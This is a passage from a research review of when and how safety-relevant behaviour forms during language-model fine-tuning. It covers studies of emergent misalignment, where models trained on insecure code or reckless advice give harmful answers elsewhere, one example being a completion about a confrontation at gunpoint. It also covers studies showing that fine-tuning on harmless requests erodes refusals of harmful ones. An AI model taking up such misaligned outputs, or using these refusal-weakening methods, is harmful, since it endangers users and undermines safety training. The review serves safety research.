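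Suppose repeat runs of the same condition in the hypothetical experiment differ by a standard deviation of 5 points. With $n$ independent runs of each condition, the standard error of either effect is $5/\sqrt{n}$, or 2.9 points for three runs. An early effect of 27 points would then be clear, but a late effect of 3 points could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to less than half of that late effect would take twelve runs of each condition. Branches trained from one step-200 checkpoint don't count as independent runs for estimating the early effect, because they share the same first 200 steps.

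The datasets may also differ in ways the researcher did not intend. Rao and colleagues trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice and found at first that about 40 safe examples realigned it, after which it resisted further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Training software can also change the planned order of the examples. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compared several orderings of its safety data and found no clear difference, but the labels recorded only the order of examples in the file, which the training software may not have followed.

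Finally, the test hazards may be too close to the training data. In Yang and Park's experiment, the models that failed to generalise matched the successful ones on problems like the training examples, so a test made of such problems would not have shown the difference. Lu and colleagues removed overlapping prompts as a precaution when they studied how the last stretch of pretraining affects refusals, but a newly worded request for a bomb recipe is still a request about weapons. A safer precaution is to leave whole categories of hazard out of both datasets and use them only for testing.

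### The closest published test

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a branching test of safety fine-tuning scored on hazards absent from the training data. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, come closest. They trained three models with DPO on about 7,400 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, in either random or easy-to-hard order, with the same number of steps and three seeds for each. A pair counted as easy if the model's answer was already closer to the safe one. The easy-to-hard order lowered the average rate of harmful answers on three outside benchmarks from 23.5% to 19.3%. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, the improvement was smaller than the variation between seeds.

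This shows that order may matter, but it does not isolate the effect of the first few hundred steps. Training made five passes through the data at a batch size of 32, so both versions of each model had seen every pair by about step 230. Also, no run went from hard to easy, so the benefit could have come from the easy examples at the start, the hard ones at the end, or the gradual progression between them.

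A simple classifier could distinguish the benchmark prompts from the training prompts almost perfectly, although it could have relied on style as much as on the type of hazard. Requests about malware and cyberattacks made up 12% of the test prompts, but they also made up 2% of the training prompts, so they were not an untrained hazard. Removing them from the training set and varying only the first 200 steps would bring the experiment much closer to a test of whether those steps cause the model's behavior on untrained hazards.

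## How quickly behaviour changes during fine-tuning

Experiments that test a model at many checkpoints show behaviour changing at very different speeds. In one set of runs, models took on new stances on political topics within the first tenth of supervised fine-tuning. In another, models had learned nearly all of their training task before any broader misbehaviour appeared. Neither experiment measures how a model responds to untrained hazards, so both are indirect evidence about safety fine-tuning.

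### Stances that shift early

Bhatia and colleagues studied how models answer contested questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They started from 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries, kept those that call for a value judgement, and sampled 50 questions on each of 11 topics. The model answered each question five times at every checkpoint. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

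Averaging these probabilities over all the questions on topic $T$ gives $v_t(T)_s$, the model's probability of taking stance $s$ at step $t$. For a training stage that runs from step $t$ to step $t'$, the two measures are

$$M_s = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s, \qquad \eta_s = \frac{n_s}{N}$$

The drift magnitude $M_s$ is the change in the probability of a stance over the whole stage. The drift time $\eta_s$ depends on $n_s$, the number of steps before that probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest level, and $N$, the total number of steps.

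The researchers fine-tuned four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Llama-3 and two from Qwen-3. They trained each model for three passes through either WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. On WildChat, Llama-3-3B's probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09, meaning that it had essentially reached its most neutral level after 9% of the steps. On Alpaca, the same model's neutral probability rose by only 0.01, while its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

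The models moved towards the stances in their training data. Of the training examples that resembled the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Because both datasets covered the test topics, the models may simply have learned quickly to imitate what they saw, which makes the result weaker evidence about untrained hazards than its speed suggests. A model could learn WildChat's neutral tone in a few hundred steps and still take much longer to settle how it responds to a request for sabotage.

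The WildChat checkpoints also came every 500 steps, which is too far apart to support a claim about the first few hundred steps. A drift time of 0.09 therefore corresponds to step 500 or a later multiple of 500.

### What preference optimisation changed

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, comparing DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO). PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. SimPO omits the frozen copy of the model that DPO uses, and mostly stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer leads the rejected one by a set margin.

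The paper describes the resulting shifts as minimal. Over the three topics it reports in detail for UltraFeedback, stances shifted by an average of about 0.09 in either direction. But the largest shift was 0.27, when SimPO raised support on climate change, which is more than Alpaca raised support for immigration during SFT.

The average was small partly because the preferred and rejected answers in both preference datasets took similar stances and differed mainly in style, which gave the model little training signal to change its position. To test this, the researchers built a dataset of answers that contrasted in values. For 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was preferred in one condition and the opposing answer in the other.

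On immigration, the three methods then gave Llama-3-3B very different results:

- PPO barely moved the model. Its support changed by 0.00 when supporting answers were preferred and by −0.02 when opposing answers were. A weaker penalty for leaving the starting point allowed larger shifts.
- DPO strongly increased support when supporting answers were preferred, with a drift magnitude of 0.53. When opposing answers were preferred, it moved the model only part of the way.
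- SimPO raised support by 0.15 when supporting answers were preferred, and took 34% of the steps to do so.

The stances from SFT therefore lasted through ordinary preference optimisation partly because the later data hardly conflicted with them. When the data did conflict with them, DPO could change them, though it worked better in the direction the model already leaned. This fits the open-outcome view better than the early-decision view, but the starting point still had an influence. A flat curve after SFT doesn't show that nothing could have changed the model's behaviour.

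### Misalignment that appears after the task is learned

The timing appears different in emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025, when GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the finding and extended it to 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters.

Schreiber and Goldstein's test has 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as deception, power and violence. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, and about a confrontation at gunpoint after training on insecure code. Since any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little, they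 counted only the difference in scores between the model trained on secure code and the one trained on insecure code.

By this measure, only 2 of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed. For each of these seven runs, the researchers looked for the last "safe" checkpoint, where the difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant. They also measured the model's insecure-code skill at that checkpoint as a percentage of its level at the end of training.

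| Model | Seed | Last safe step, out of about 40 | Examples seen by then | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 4,096 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% |

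On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the alignment difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base showed no significant misalignment at step 36 but did at step 40. These results count against the view that the first steps decide how a model generalises. That view depends on the model having little left to learn from training once it fits its examples, but the models' behaviour on unrelated questions changed after they had learned most of the task, even though the training data stayed the same.

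The size of this problem depends partly on what counts as early. Step 8 of 40 is late relative to the task but only a fifth of the way through the run. By then the model has trained on 1,024 examples, which a run with a batch size of 4 would reach at step 256. Counted this way, DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned soon after the first few hundred steps of a typical small fine-tuning run. The last safe checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base would be at step 1,152, which is much harder to call early.

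### When misalignment really begins

The change may also have begun before the last safe step. With 720 completions per model, a small shift can go undetected for several checkpoints, and because the researchers worked backwards from the end of training, one noisy checkpoint could make the onset look later than it was. The cut-off can also separate nearly identical results. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B ended with a difference of 0.99 points and a p-value of 0.051, so the run counted as unaffected, while Qwen3-235B's difference of 1.02 points was highly significant.

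Under adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as the model trained on secure code. But the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version, so its apparently safe checkpoint had already changed in a way that the ordinary test missed. Schreiber and Goldstein did not test whether the first steps had already made later misalignment unavoidable, which they could have done by continuing training from the safe checkpoints on secure code.

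The timing also depends on the training data and, even within a single run, on which behaviour the researcher measures. When the same team trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned on the sentence test, at an average of 38.6% progress compared with 93% for code. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that medical recklessness is much closer in meaning than code is to the test's questions about harm and safety. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run from the last row of the table got worse from about step 3, when it had learned 5.9% of the coding task. Its broader misalignment did not appear until after step 36.

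Step counts may also be misleading. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) plotted misalignment against training loss instead of steps. In most of their runs, misalignment grew roughly with the logarithm of the loss as the loss fell. If that relation held exactly, each halving of the loss would add the same amount of misalignment. If the loss fell from 2 to 0.25, or three halvings, then by 0.5 the model would have made 86% of the total reduction in loss but only two thirds of the increase in misalignment. Misalignment would therefore lag behind learning of the task without any sudden event. This can explain only part of the delay that Schreiber and Goldstein found, because they measured coding skill rather than loss and used different models.

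Zhang and colleagues also tried several learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset. None gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss. In the GPT-4o experiment, where no intermediate checkpoints were available, Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and its misalignment fell by 76.5%. How far training moves the model seems to matter more than the number of training steps.

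Most of these experiments start with a model that behaves well and train it on bad examples, which is the reverse of safety fine-tuning, so they are at best indirect evidence about it. They also provide little evidence about refusals. The misaligned GPT-4o still refused 98.1% of the requests in a standard test of harmful prompts, compared with 99.0% before fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment mostly shows up as harmful answers to harmless questions, so its timing could differ from that of any change in refusals.

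### Early rises that fade

Wang and colleagues measured refusals more directly. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless requests that the models tended to refuse, paired with helpful answers. Learning to answer these requests can also weaken refusals of harmful ones, even though the data contains no harmful answers.

The researchers tracked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct over 300 steps of fine-tuning on several versions of such data. In one version, the model could fit the answers by learning to ignore a superficial pattern in the prompts. The model's compliance with harmful requests rose early, then fell most of the way back by step 300, even though nobody had changed the data or added safety examples. Without such a pattern, compliance also fell somewhat after its early rise but stayed higher. Measuring compliance during the early rise would have overstated the lasting damage in both runs.

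The effect of the strongest dataset lasted longer. On a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), the model's average score was 2.56 at step 300 and 2.47 when the researchers extended the run to 1,000 steps. With the unmodified harmless data, the score was 1.04 at both points. The attack success rate at step 1,000 was 94%, but this counts as successes any harmless answers that lacked a stock refusal phrase.

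Diluting the strongest dataset with ordinary examples changed both the size of the effect and how long it lasted. With the total fixed at 1,000 examples, the attack success rate at step 1,000 was 15% when half the examples came from the strongest dataset, 30% when seven tenths did, and 72% when nine tenths did. Some intermediate mixtures produced a large spike that later partly reversed. The extended runs used one small model, and all started from a finished, safety-trained model. Still, they give good reason not to infer the final outcome from an early change, because one run that gets worse in the first few hundred steps may recover while another does not.

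### Steep curves and phase transitions

Researchers sometimes describe a sudden change in training as a phase transition. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the behaviour of a large system when some condition passes a critical value, as when water boils. An order parameter is a quantity that takes clearly different values before and after the change, such as density for boiling water. In fine-tuning, the condition could be the number of steps, and the order parameter could be the probability that the model refuses requests about a fixed set of untrained hazards.

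Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, look for such changes without choosing a behaviour in advance. At each point in training, they compare the text a model produces just before that point with the text it produces just after. One of the distances they discuss is the total variation distance,

$$D(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

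where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of producing text $x$ before and after. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. A peak in the distance marks a possible transition.

A steep curve alone is not enough, because the way a model turns its internal scores into words can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model chooses between opening its answer with a refusal and opening it with compliance, and let $g$ be the refusal's logit minus the compliance's logit. The softmax then gives the refusal a probability of

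$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

If $g$ starts at −5 and rises by 0.1 at every step, the refusal probability is 0.7% at the start, 12% after 30 steps, 50% after 50, 88% after 70 and 99.3% after 100. About three quarters of the increase in refusal probability happens in the middle 40 steps, although $g$ rises by the same amount at every step. If the software always picks the more likely opening, the model switches from never refusing this request to always refusing it at around step 50. The first 30 steps raise the refusal probability by only about 11 percentage points, but they account for 60% of the rise in $g$ needed to reach that switch.

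Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found jumps of this kind in real models. They fine-tuned five models on ten sentences where the correct word had a close synonym, such as "shame" and "guilt". After every step they computed a score from the model's word probabilities and the similarity between its embeddings, the vectors that represent the words. The score sometimes jumped sharply. The jumps also occurred when they froze the embeddings, so they traced them to the softmax rather than to a sudden rearrangement of the embeddings. The task was deliberately narrow, and they caution against applying their numbers to general fine-tuning.

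Frequent checkpoints and continuous scores help distinguish a real transition from a steep but smooth change. Physicists also compare systems of different sizes, because a true phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows. Schreiber and Goldstein found more severe misalignment in larger models, but this does not show whether the transition is also sharper in them.

A gradual change can also look abrupt if the training steps get larger. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tested this for a language model in pretraining by replacing the step count with other measures of progress, such as how far the weights had moved from their starting values, and the change was still abrupt. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that, across five seeds, several continuous measures of the words that small models produced changed in the same part of training,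 while the loss declined smoothly. Average word length, for example, rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. Several measures changing together is better evidence of an abrupt change than a jump in one score, although measures taken from the same text are not fully independent.

An average can also hide sudden changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that a model may acquire many separate abilities abruptly while its total loss falls smoothly, because the abilities appear at different times. The same could happen with refusals. If a model began to refuse 20 kinds of hazard at 20 different steps, its overall refusal rate would rise gradually even though each change was abrupt. Plotting each kind of hazard separately would reveal these changes.

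The evidence for true phase transitions in fine-tuning is thin. Rao and colleagues looked for an internal marker of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by checking whether the weights of a small LoRA adapter changed direction sharply during training, as earlier work had reported. They found a sharp change around step 200 of the first round of training on risky financial advice, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. It also did not reappear when they trained the model on safe advice and then on risky advice again.

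*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) examined refusals in four models. In TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral, the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at around 2 to 3% throughout fine-tuning, even though the models' internal representations changed considerably. In Phi-3, which had already learned to follow instructions, the rate rose to between 8 and 40%, depending on the training objective. The speed of visible change therefore depends on the model's starting point.

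### Sudden changes and permanent ones

A sudden change in behaviour may not last. With very short prompts, Arnold and colleagues saw sharp peaks at three points in the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open models. Each time, the output changed at a single checkpoint and then returned almost to what it had been before, and they did not count these peaks as transitions between two lasting kinds of behaviour. A gradual change can still be very hard to undo.

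How lasting a change is depends on how much training it takes to reverse it. Some physical systems show hysteresis, meaning that a change and its reversal happen under different conditions. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid well below 0°C, but once frozen it does not melt until it warms to 0°C. Suppose 1,000 examples change a model's behaviour. The change was quick but not lasting if 1,000 opposite examples reverse it, and lasting if reversing it takes 10,000, however steep the original curve was.

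A sudden change is still useful to a researcher because it narrows down which training steps to examine. If refusals of sabotage requests jump between steps 180 and 200, the researcher can take the checkpoints from those two steps and train both on the same new data. If the copy from step 180 follows the new data while the copy from step 200 keeps refusing, something in those 20 steps made the behaviour harder to change. If both copies end up behaving alike, the jump had no lasting effect.

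## Whether training runs become trapped in one way of generalising

A training run is trapped when further training improves the model at its task without changing how it generalises. The early-decision view depends on such traps, because without them later steps could undo the effects of the first few hundred. The strongest evidence that traps exist comes from 2022 experiments on small text classifiers. Later work on generative models supports some of their findings.

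### Measuring the barrier between two models

A researcher can average two models of the same design weight by weight, or mix them in any other proportion. This is linear interpolation. If the models have weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the mixture is

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from model B to model A. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models lie in the same basin. If it rises in between, there is a barrier, whose height is the largest rise above the loss expected from the two ends:

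$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{\alpha}\Big[L(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

Barrier height can miss a real divide. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.40, 0.20, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.40. No point is worse than the two ends, so the barrier height is zero. But the line clearly crosses two separate low regions with a ridge between them. The convexity gap picks this up by taking the highest barrier on any part of the line:

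$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{\beta,\gamma}\ \mathrm{BH}(\theta_\beta,\theta_\gamma)$$

In the example, the stretch from the second point to the fourth has a barrier of $0.35 - 0.20 = 0.15$, so the convexity gap is 0.15.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) says that a straight low-loss path usually connects two models if they share the early part of their training, or if a researcher reorders one model's neurons to match the other's. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model share all of its pretraining, so one might expect them to end in the same basin, as experiments on image classifiers had found.

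### BERT models with different shortcuts

Text classifiers turned out to be different. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, fine-tuned on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the classifier head, a small new layer that turns BERT's internal representation into a label.

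The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test questions. Juneja and colleagues then used a diagnostic set, which contains examples built to expose a particular shortcut. A model that relies on shared words, for instance, will wrongly label "The cat scared the dog" as following from "The dog scared the cat".

When the researchers grouped the models by the convexity gap between each pair, they found two clusters. The smaller one, with 12 models, treated sentences more or less as unordered bags of words:

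| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test questions | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy where shared words mislead | 30.1% | 9.6% |

Guessing would score 50% on the second test, so neither cluster had learned to read the sentences properly. The larger cluster also relied on a shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any complete phrase inside it. The seed determined which of two flawed strategies a model learned, and a developer looking only at the ordinary test score would barely have noticed the difference.

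The clusters do not seem to result from how the networks' neurons happen to be numbered, since the researchers looked for a reordering of the neurons that would align the models and found none. The sharpness of the minimum, a popular explanation for why some networks generalise better, predicted the diagnostic score much less well than the basin did.

### How firmly the basins held

The models in the worse cluster might just have needed more training. To check this, Juneja and colleagues grouped 100 models at three stages of fine-tuning on a second task, spotting duplicate questions. As training went on, models near the edge of the worse cluster drifted towards the better one, while models near the middle of either cluster moved closer to its centre. The researchers concluded that basins can trap a run and that its final strategy may be predictable early.

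This is evidence of trapping, but it comes from the task where the strategies differed least. The two clusters scored 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100 on the diagnostic set for duplicate questions. The gap between the clusters, relative to the spread within the larger one, was wider on the ordinary test. The researchers suspected that the diagnostic set did not capture the real difference between the clusters.

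The experiment is also weak evidence about the first few hundred steps. Three passes through about 400,000 question pairs, at 32 pairs per step, take up to 37,500 steps. The learning rate rose for the first tenth of the run, so at step 300 it had reached only about 8% of its peak. Google's training script then lowers the rate steadily to zero, which alone could cause some of the settling.

The researchers also didn't try to push a model out of its basin with different data. A barrier on the straight line between two models doesn't trap either of them. On the sentence task, they found curved paths from one kind of model to the other along which the loss stayed nearly constant. Training on the same data created no pressure for the central models to follow such a path, but new examples that penalised the shortcut might have.

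Yang and Park did try new data, although on a much simpler model. They pretrained small networks on the positions of cities, never relating a city in the Americas to one anywhere else, and each network formed two separate maps. They then supplied the missing relations in fine-tuning, but the network did not learn to generalise across the two groups in any of 25 runs. It succeeded only when they also pulled its internal representation towards that of a network pretrained on both groups together. The network could therefore hold a joint map, but ordinary fine-tuning on the missing relations did not produce one. In this case the network became trapped during pretraining, which favours the prior view over the early-decision view.

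The BERT experiments are harder to extend to safety fine-tuning because each run on the two main tasks started with a random classifier head, whereas a chat model that learns to refuse keeps its output layer from pretraining. When Juneja and colleagues trained the head before the rest of the network, the strong clustering disappeared. Random heads can't be the whole explanation, though. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, 48 runs differed only in data order, yet one still landed apart from the others. That run also generalised better than the rest to sentences from unfamiliar sources.

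RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters and also did better on examples where shared words mislead. If that trend continued with more pretraining, large modern models would have no separate basins.

### Larger and generative models

The trend does not seem to continue. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a model partway through training, added a little noise to the weights of one, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. Without the noise the copies would end up identical, so any barrier between them at the end comes from that one change.

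They applied this to OLMo-1B, a generative model with about a billion parameters, while fine-tuning it on school maths problems for 5,000 steps. Nudges produced higher barriers when they came earlier or were larger. More pretraining could also make the model less stable. They tested checkpoints that had seen 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and later checkpoints led to higher barriers. BERT showed the same tendency on some tasks. Kirk had expected heavier pretraining to make fine-tuning runs more alike, and these results are evidence against that as a general rule.

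The finding that early nudges matter more gives some support to the early-decision view. It held for BERT even on a task with only 500 steps of fine-tuning, which is close to the length of many safety runs. However, early nudges may matter more because they have more steps in which to grow. The barriers measure loss on the training problems, and the experiment did not test whether the two copies of OLMo would handle unfamiliar problems differently, which is what matters for safety fine-tuning.

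The seed can change the outcome in larger models. Schreiber and Goldstein found three that were misaligned with only one seed. But a difference in scores doesn't show that two runs are in separate basins.

During pretraining, large models do not appear to get trapped in one way of generalising. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested saved checkpoints of OLMo3 on questions where a shallow pattern competes with the real task. In one test, the model is given sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer is 8. A model that continues the pattern outputs 4. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on common benchmarks stayed stable.

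Ordinary optimisation noise does not explain these swings. A single training step barely changed the model's answers, even at a large learning rate, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. The swings also affected fine-tuning, as the same insecure-code training left some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. A model can therefore move between two ways of generalising very late in pretraining, with no change in the kind of data it sees. But neighbouring checkpoints in that example are 20 billion tokens apart, far more than a typical safety fine-tuning run contains. A model that changes how it generalises after 20 billion tokens might still be stuck in one way of generalising for the whole of fine-tuning.

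Some safety researchers use the word "basin" differently, to mean the region around a model's original weights in which it stays safe. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) moved the weights of safety-trained models in random directions and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. The models lost their safety almost at once beyond the edge of this region, which the paper calls a safety basin. Its size depends on the model. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), the safety basin was as wide as the one for basic capabilities in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral.

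A wide safety basin protects a model against random changes to its weights, but training doesn't change weights at random. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains in its review of the idea that fine-tuning on harmful data moves a model out of the basin, while a mixture of harmful and safe data can keep it inside. The basin's edge marks where one model's refusals fail. It does not separate a model that refuses sabotage from one that refuses only weapons and drugs. A direct repeat of the BERT experiment would have to group many safety-trained models by the barriers between them and compare the groups on untrained hazards.

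### Looking for a better-aligned outcome

Zhang and colleagues looked for alternative outcomes in a setting closer to safety research. They used LoRA adapters to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. If such a run can generalise in more than one way, some training method might teach the model the bad advice just as well while doing less damage to its behaviour elsewhere.

To find one, the researchers changed how the learning rate rose and fell over about 300 steps. Some runs followed a smooth decline, with or without restarts, after a warm-up of 5, 30 or 80 steps. Others raised and lowered the rate repeatedly in one of three patterns. The researchers then compared the runs using what they call the Max Score Difference:

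$$\text{Max Score Difference} = \max_{A,B\,:\,L_A < L_B}\,(S_A - S_B)$$

Here $L$ is a run's loss on the financial data and $S$ is its average score for alignment or harmlessness on other questions, from 0 to 100. A run with a lower loss has learned more of the bad advice, and would normally be less aligned. A large value means that at least one run learned the advice better than another run and still scored higher.

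With the 24 questions from the original research on emergent misalignment, the value was 16 to 17 points. This is a maximum over many pairs, so it tends to come from the pair whose gap chance inflated most, and chance has a large effect with only 24 questions. On a set of harmful questions, the alignment gap shrank from 14.4 points with 24 questions to 1.5 points with 320. On everyday questions, it fell from 9.9 points with 24 questions to 4.1 with 200.

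The runs averaged only 18 out of 100 on the questions that gave the figure of 1.5, so they had little room to differ. The everyday questions are a fairer test because the runs averaged 68 for harmlessness on them, and the largest gap was still only about 4 points. Loss on the financial data predicted misalignment well throughout, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment on the full set of harmful questions.

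This is mild evidence against the early-decision view. If the warm-up is linear, lengthening it from 5 steps to 80 roughly halves the total learning rate over the first 80 steps. The loss curves differed early on but later converged, and no schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model. The size of the early steps seems to have mattered little for this model and dataset.

The result is only mild evidence because all the runs trained on the same bad advice, so the experiment doesn't test what different early data would have done. Zhang and colleagues also note that their runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce misalignment. The scores they compared can't distinguish these cases, though interpolating between the finished models could have helped. Models with similar average scores can also use different strategies, as happened with BERT. The result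 still suggests that changing the learning-rate schedule is unlikely to rescue a run whose data teaches the wrong thing.

### Predicting the damage before fine-tuning

If the runs all generalised in much the same way, something they had in common may have caused it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model's state before fine-tuning was part of the cause. They ran each test question through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They measured how strongly these pointed along 150 random directions, then fitted a regression to predict how harmless the answer to each question would be after fine-tuning.

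The predictions explained roughly 20 to 50% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fitting (the cross-validated $R^2$). As a check, the researchers shuffled the scores 200 times, and no shuffled version did as well. Activations from the base model, which had no safety training, predicted the scores about as well as those from the instruction-tuned model that the researchers fine-tuned.

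The prior view predicts something like this result, but the result supports that view less strongly than it first appears to. The regression predicts which questions will get harmful answers, not which runs will go wrong. It also leaves roughly half or more of the variation unexplained. Zhang and colleagues note that if the starting model determined everything, each question would get nearly the same score whichever narrow dataset the model was fine-tuned on, but this did not happen.

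In safety fine-tuning, the method might still help a developer predict which untrained hazards a model will handle badly, so that those could be tested first. The regression would need to be fitted to scores from earlier fine-tuned models, and nobody knows yet whether it would carry over from bad financial advice to refusals.

### When the path is nearly straight

Reinforcement learning offers a different kind of evidence, because its path can be surprisingly simple. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted each model's starting weights from its later weights. They then split the change in each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

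$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece is the product of two vectors, $u_i$ and $v_i$, like a rank-1 LoRA adapter, and $\sigma_i$ is its size. The researchers kept only the largest piece, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and added it to the starting model. On average, this recovered about 99% of the fully trained model's performance on reasoning benchmarks.

The vector $u_1$ in that largest piece also moved along nearly a straight line during training. Cai and colleagues used this to forecast the final weights. They fitted a line relating the early checkpoints to their scores on a maths benchmark, extended it to a target score, and read off the weights at that point. The table gives the average scores on six benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base, trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms:

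| Algorithm | After 10% of training | Forecast from 10% | After 40% of training | Forecast from 40% | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.6 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 39.4 | 43.4 | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 39.9 | 43.7 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

Using the first 10% of the run, the forecast closed between a third and a half of the remaining gap to the fully trained model. Using the first 40%, it closed nearly all of the gap for DAPO, two thirds for GRPO and about half for RLOO. Early checkpoints therefore contain much information about where training is heading, but the first tenth of a run was not enough to predict its end. The researchers suggest that updates are scattered at the start and later settle into one direction, which would count against the idea that the first steps decide the outcome.

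All of these scores measure reasoning, mostly in maths, which is close to what the training rewarded. To forecast behaviour on untrained hazards, a developer would need the same straight-line relation to hold for hazards that the reward did not cover. The pattern also did not appear in supervised fine-tuning or in distillation, where a model learns to imitate another. Updates in both were ten to a hundred times larger than in reinforcement learning and spread over many more directions. Many developers teach refusals through supervised fine-tuning, so the result can't be assumed to hold for that stage. It may apply to a later stage of safety training that uses reinforcement learning, but Cai and colleagues did not test one.

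A training path can be perfectly predictable and still be reversible. In the earlier example of strategies A and B, exact updates make the whole path predictable from the starting probabilities, yet adding sabotage requests to the training data changes the outcome. Cai and colleagues forecast how training would proceed if the data and rewards stayed the same. Testing whether a run is trapped would require a branching experiment that changes the rewards partway through.

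## Whether the direction was set before fine-tuning began

If the prior view is right and the starting model determines how safety fine-tuning generalises, then changing its earlier training while keeping the fine-tuning data the same should change how the finished model responds to untrained hazards. Researchers can test this without looking inside a model. Zhang and colleagues found a hint that the starting model matters, because activations recorded before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would later get harmful answers. Four studies from 2026 go further and change the starting model itself.

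### Safety data at different points in pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when safety data entered the mix. They took the data from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), where the full method had cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4% on standard benchmarks. The data includes harmful web text that a language model has rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. Harmful documents also contain a special warning tag throughout, so the model learns to predict the tag when text turns unsafe.

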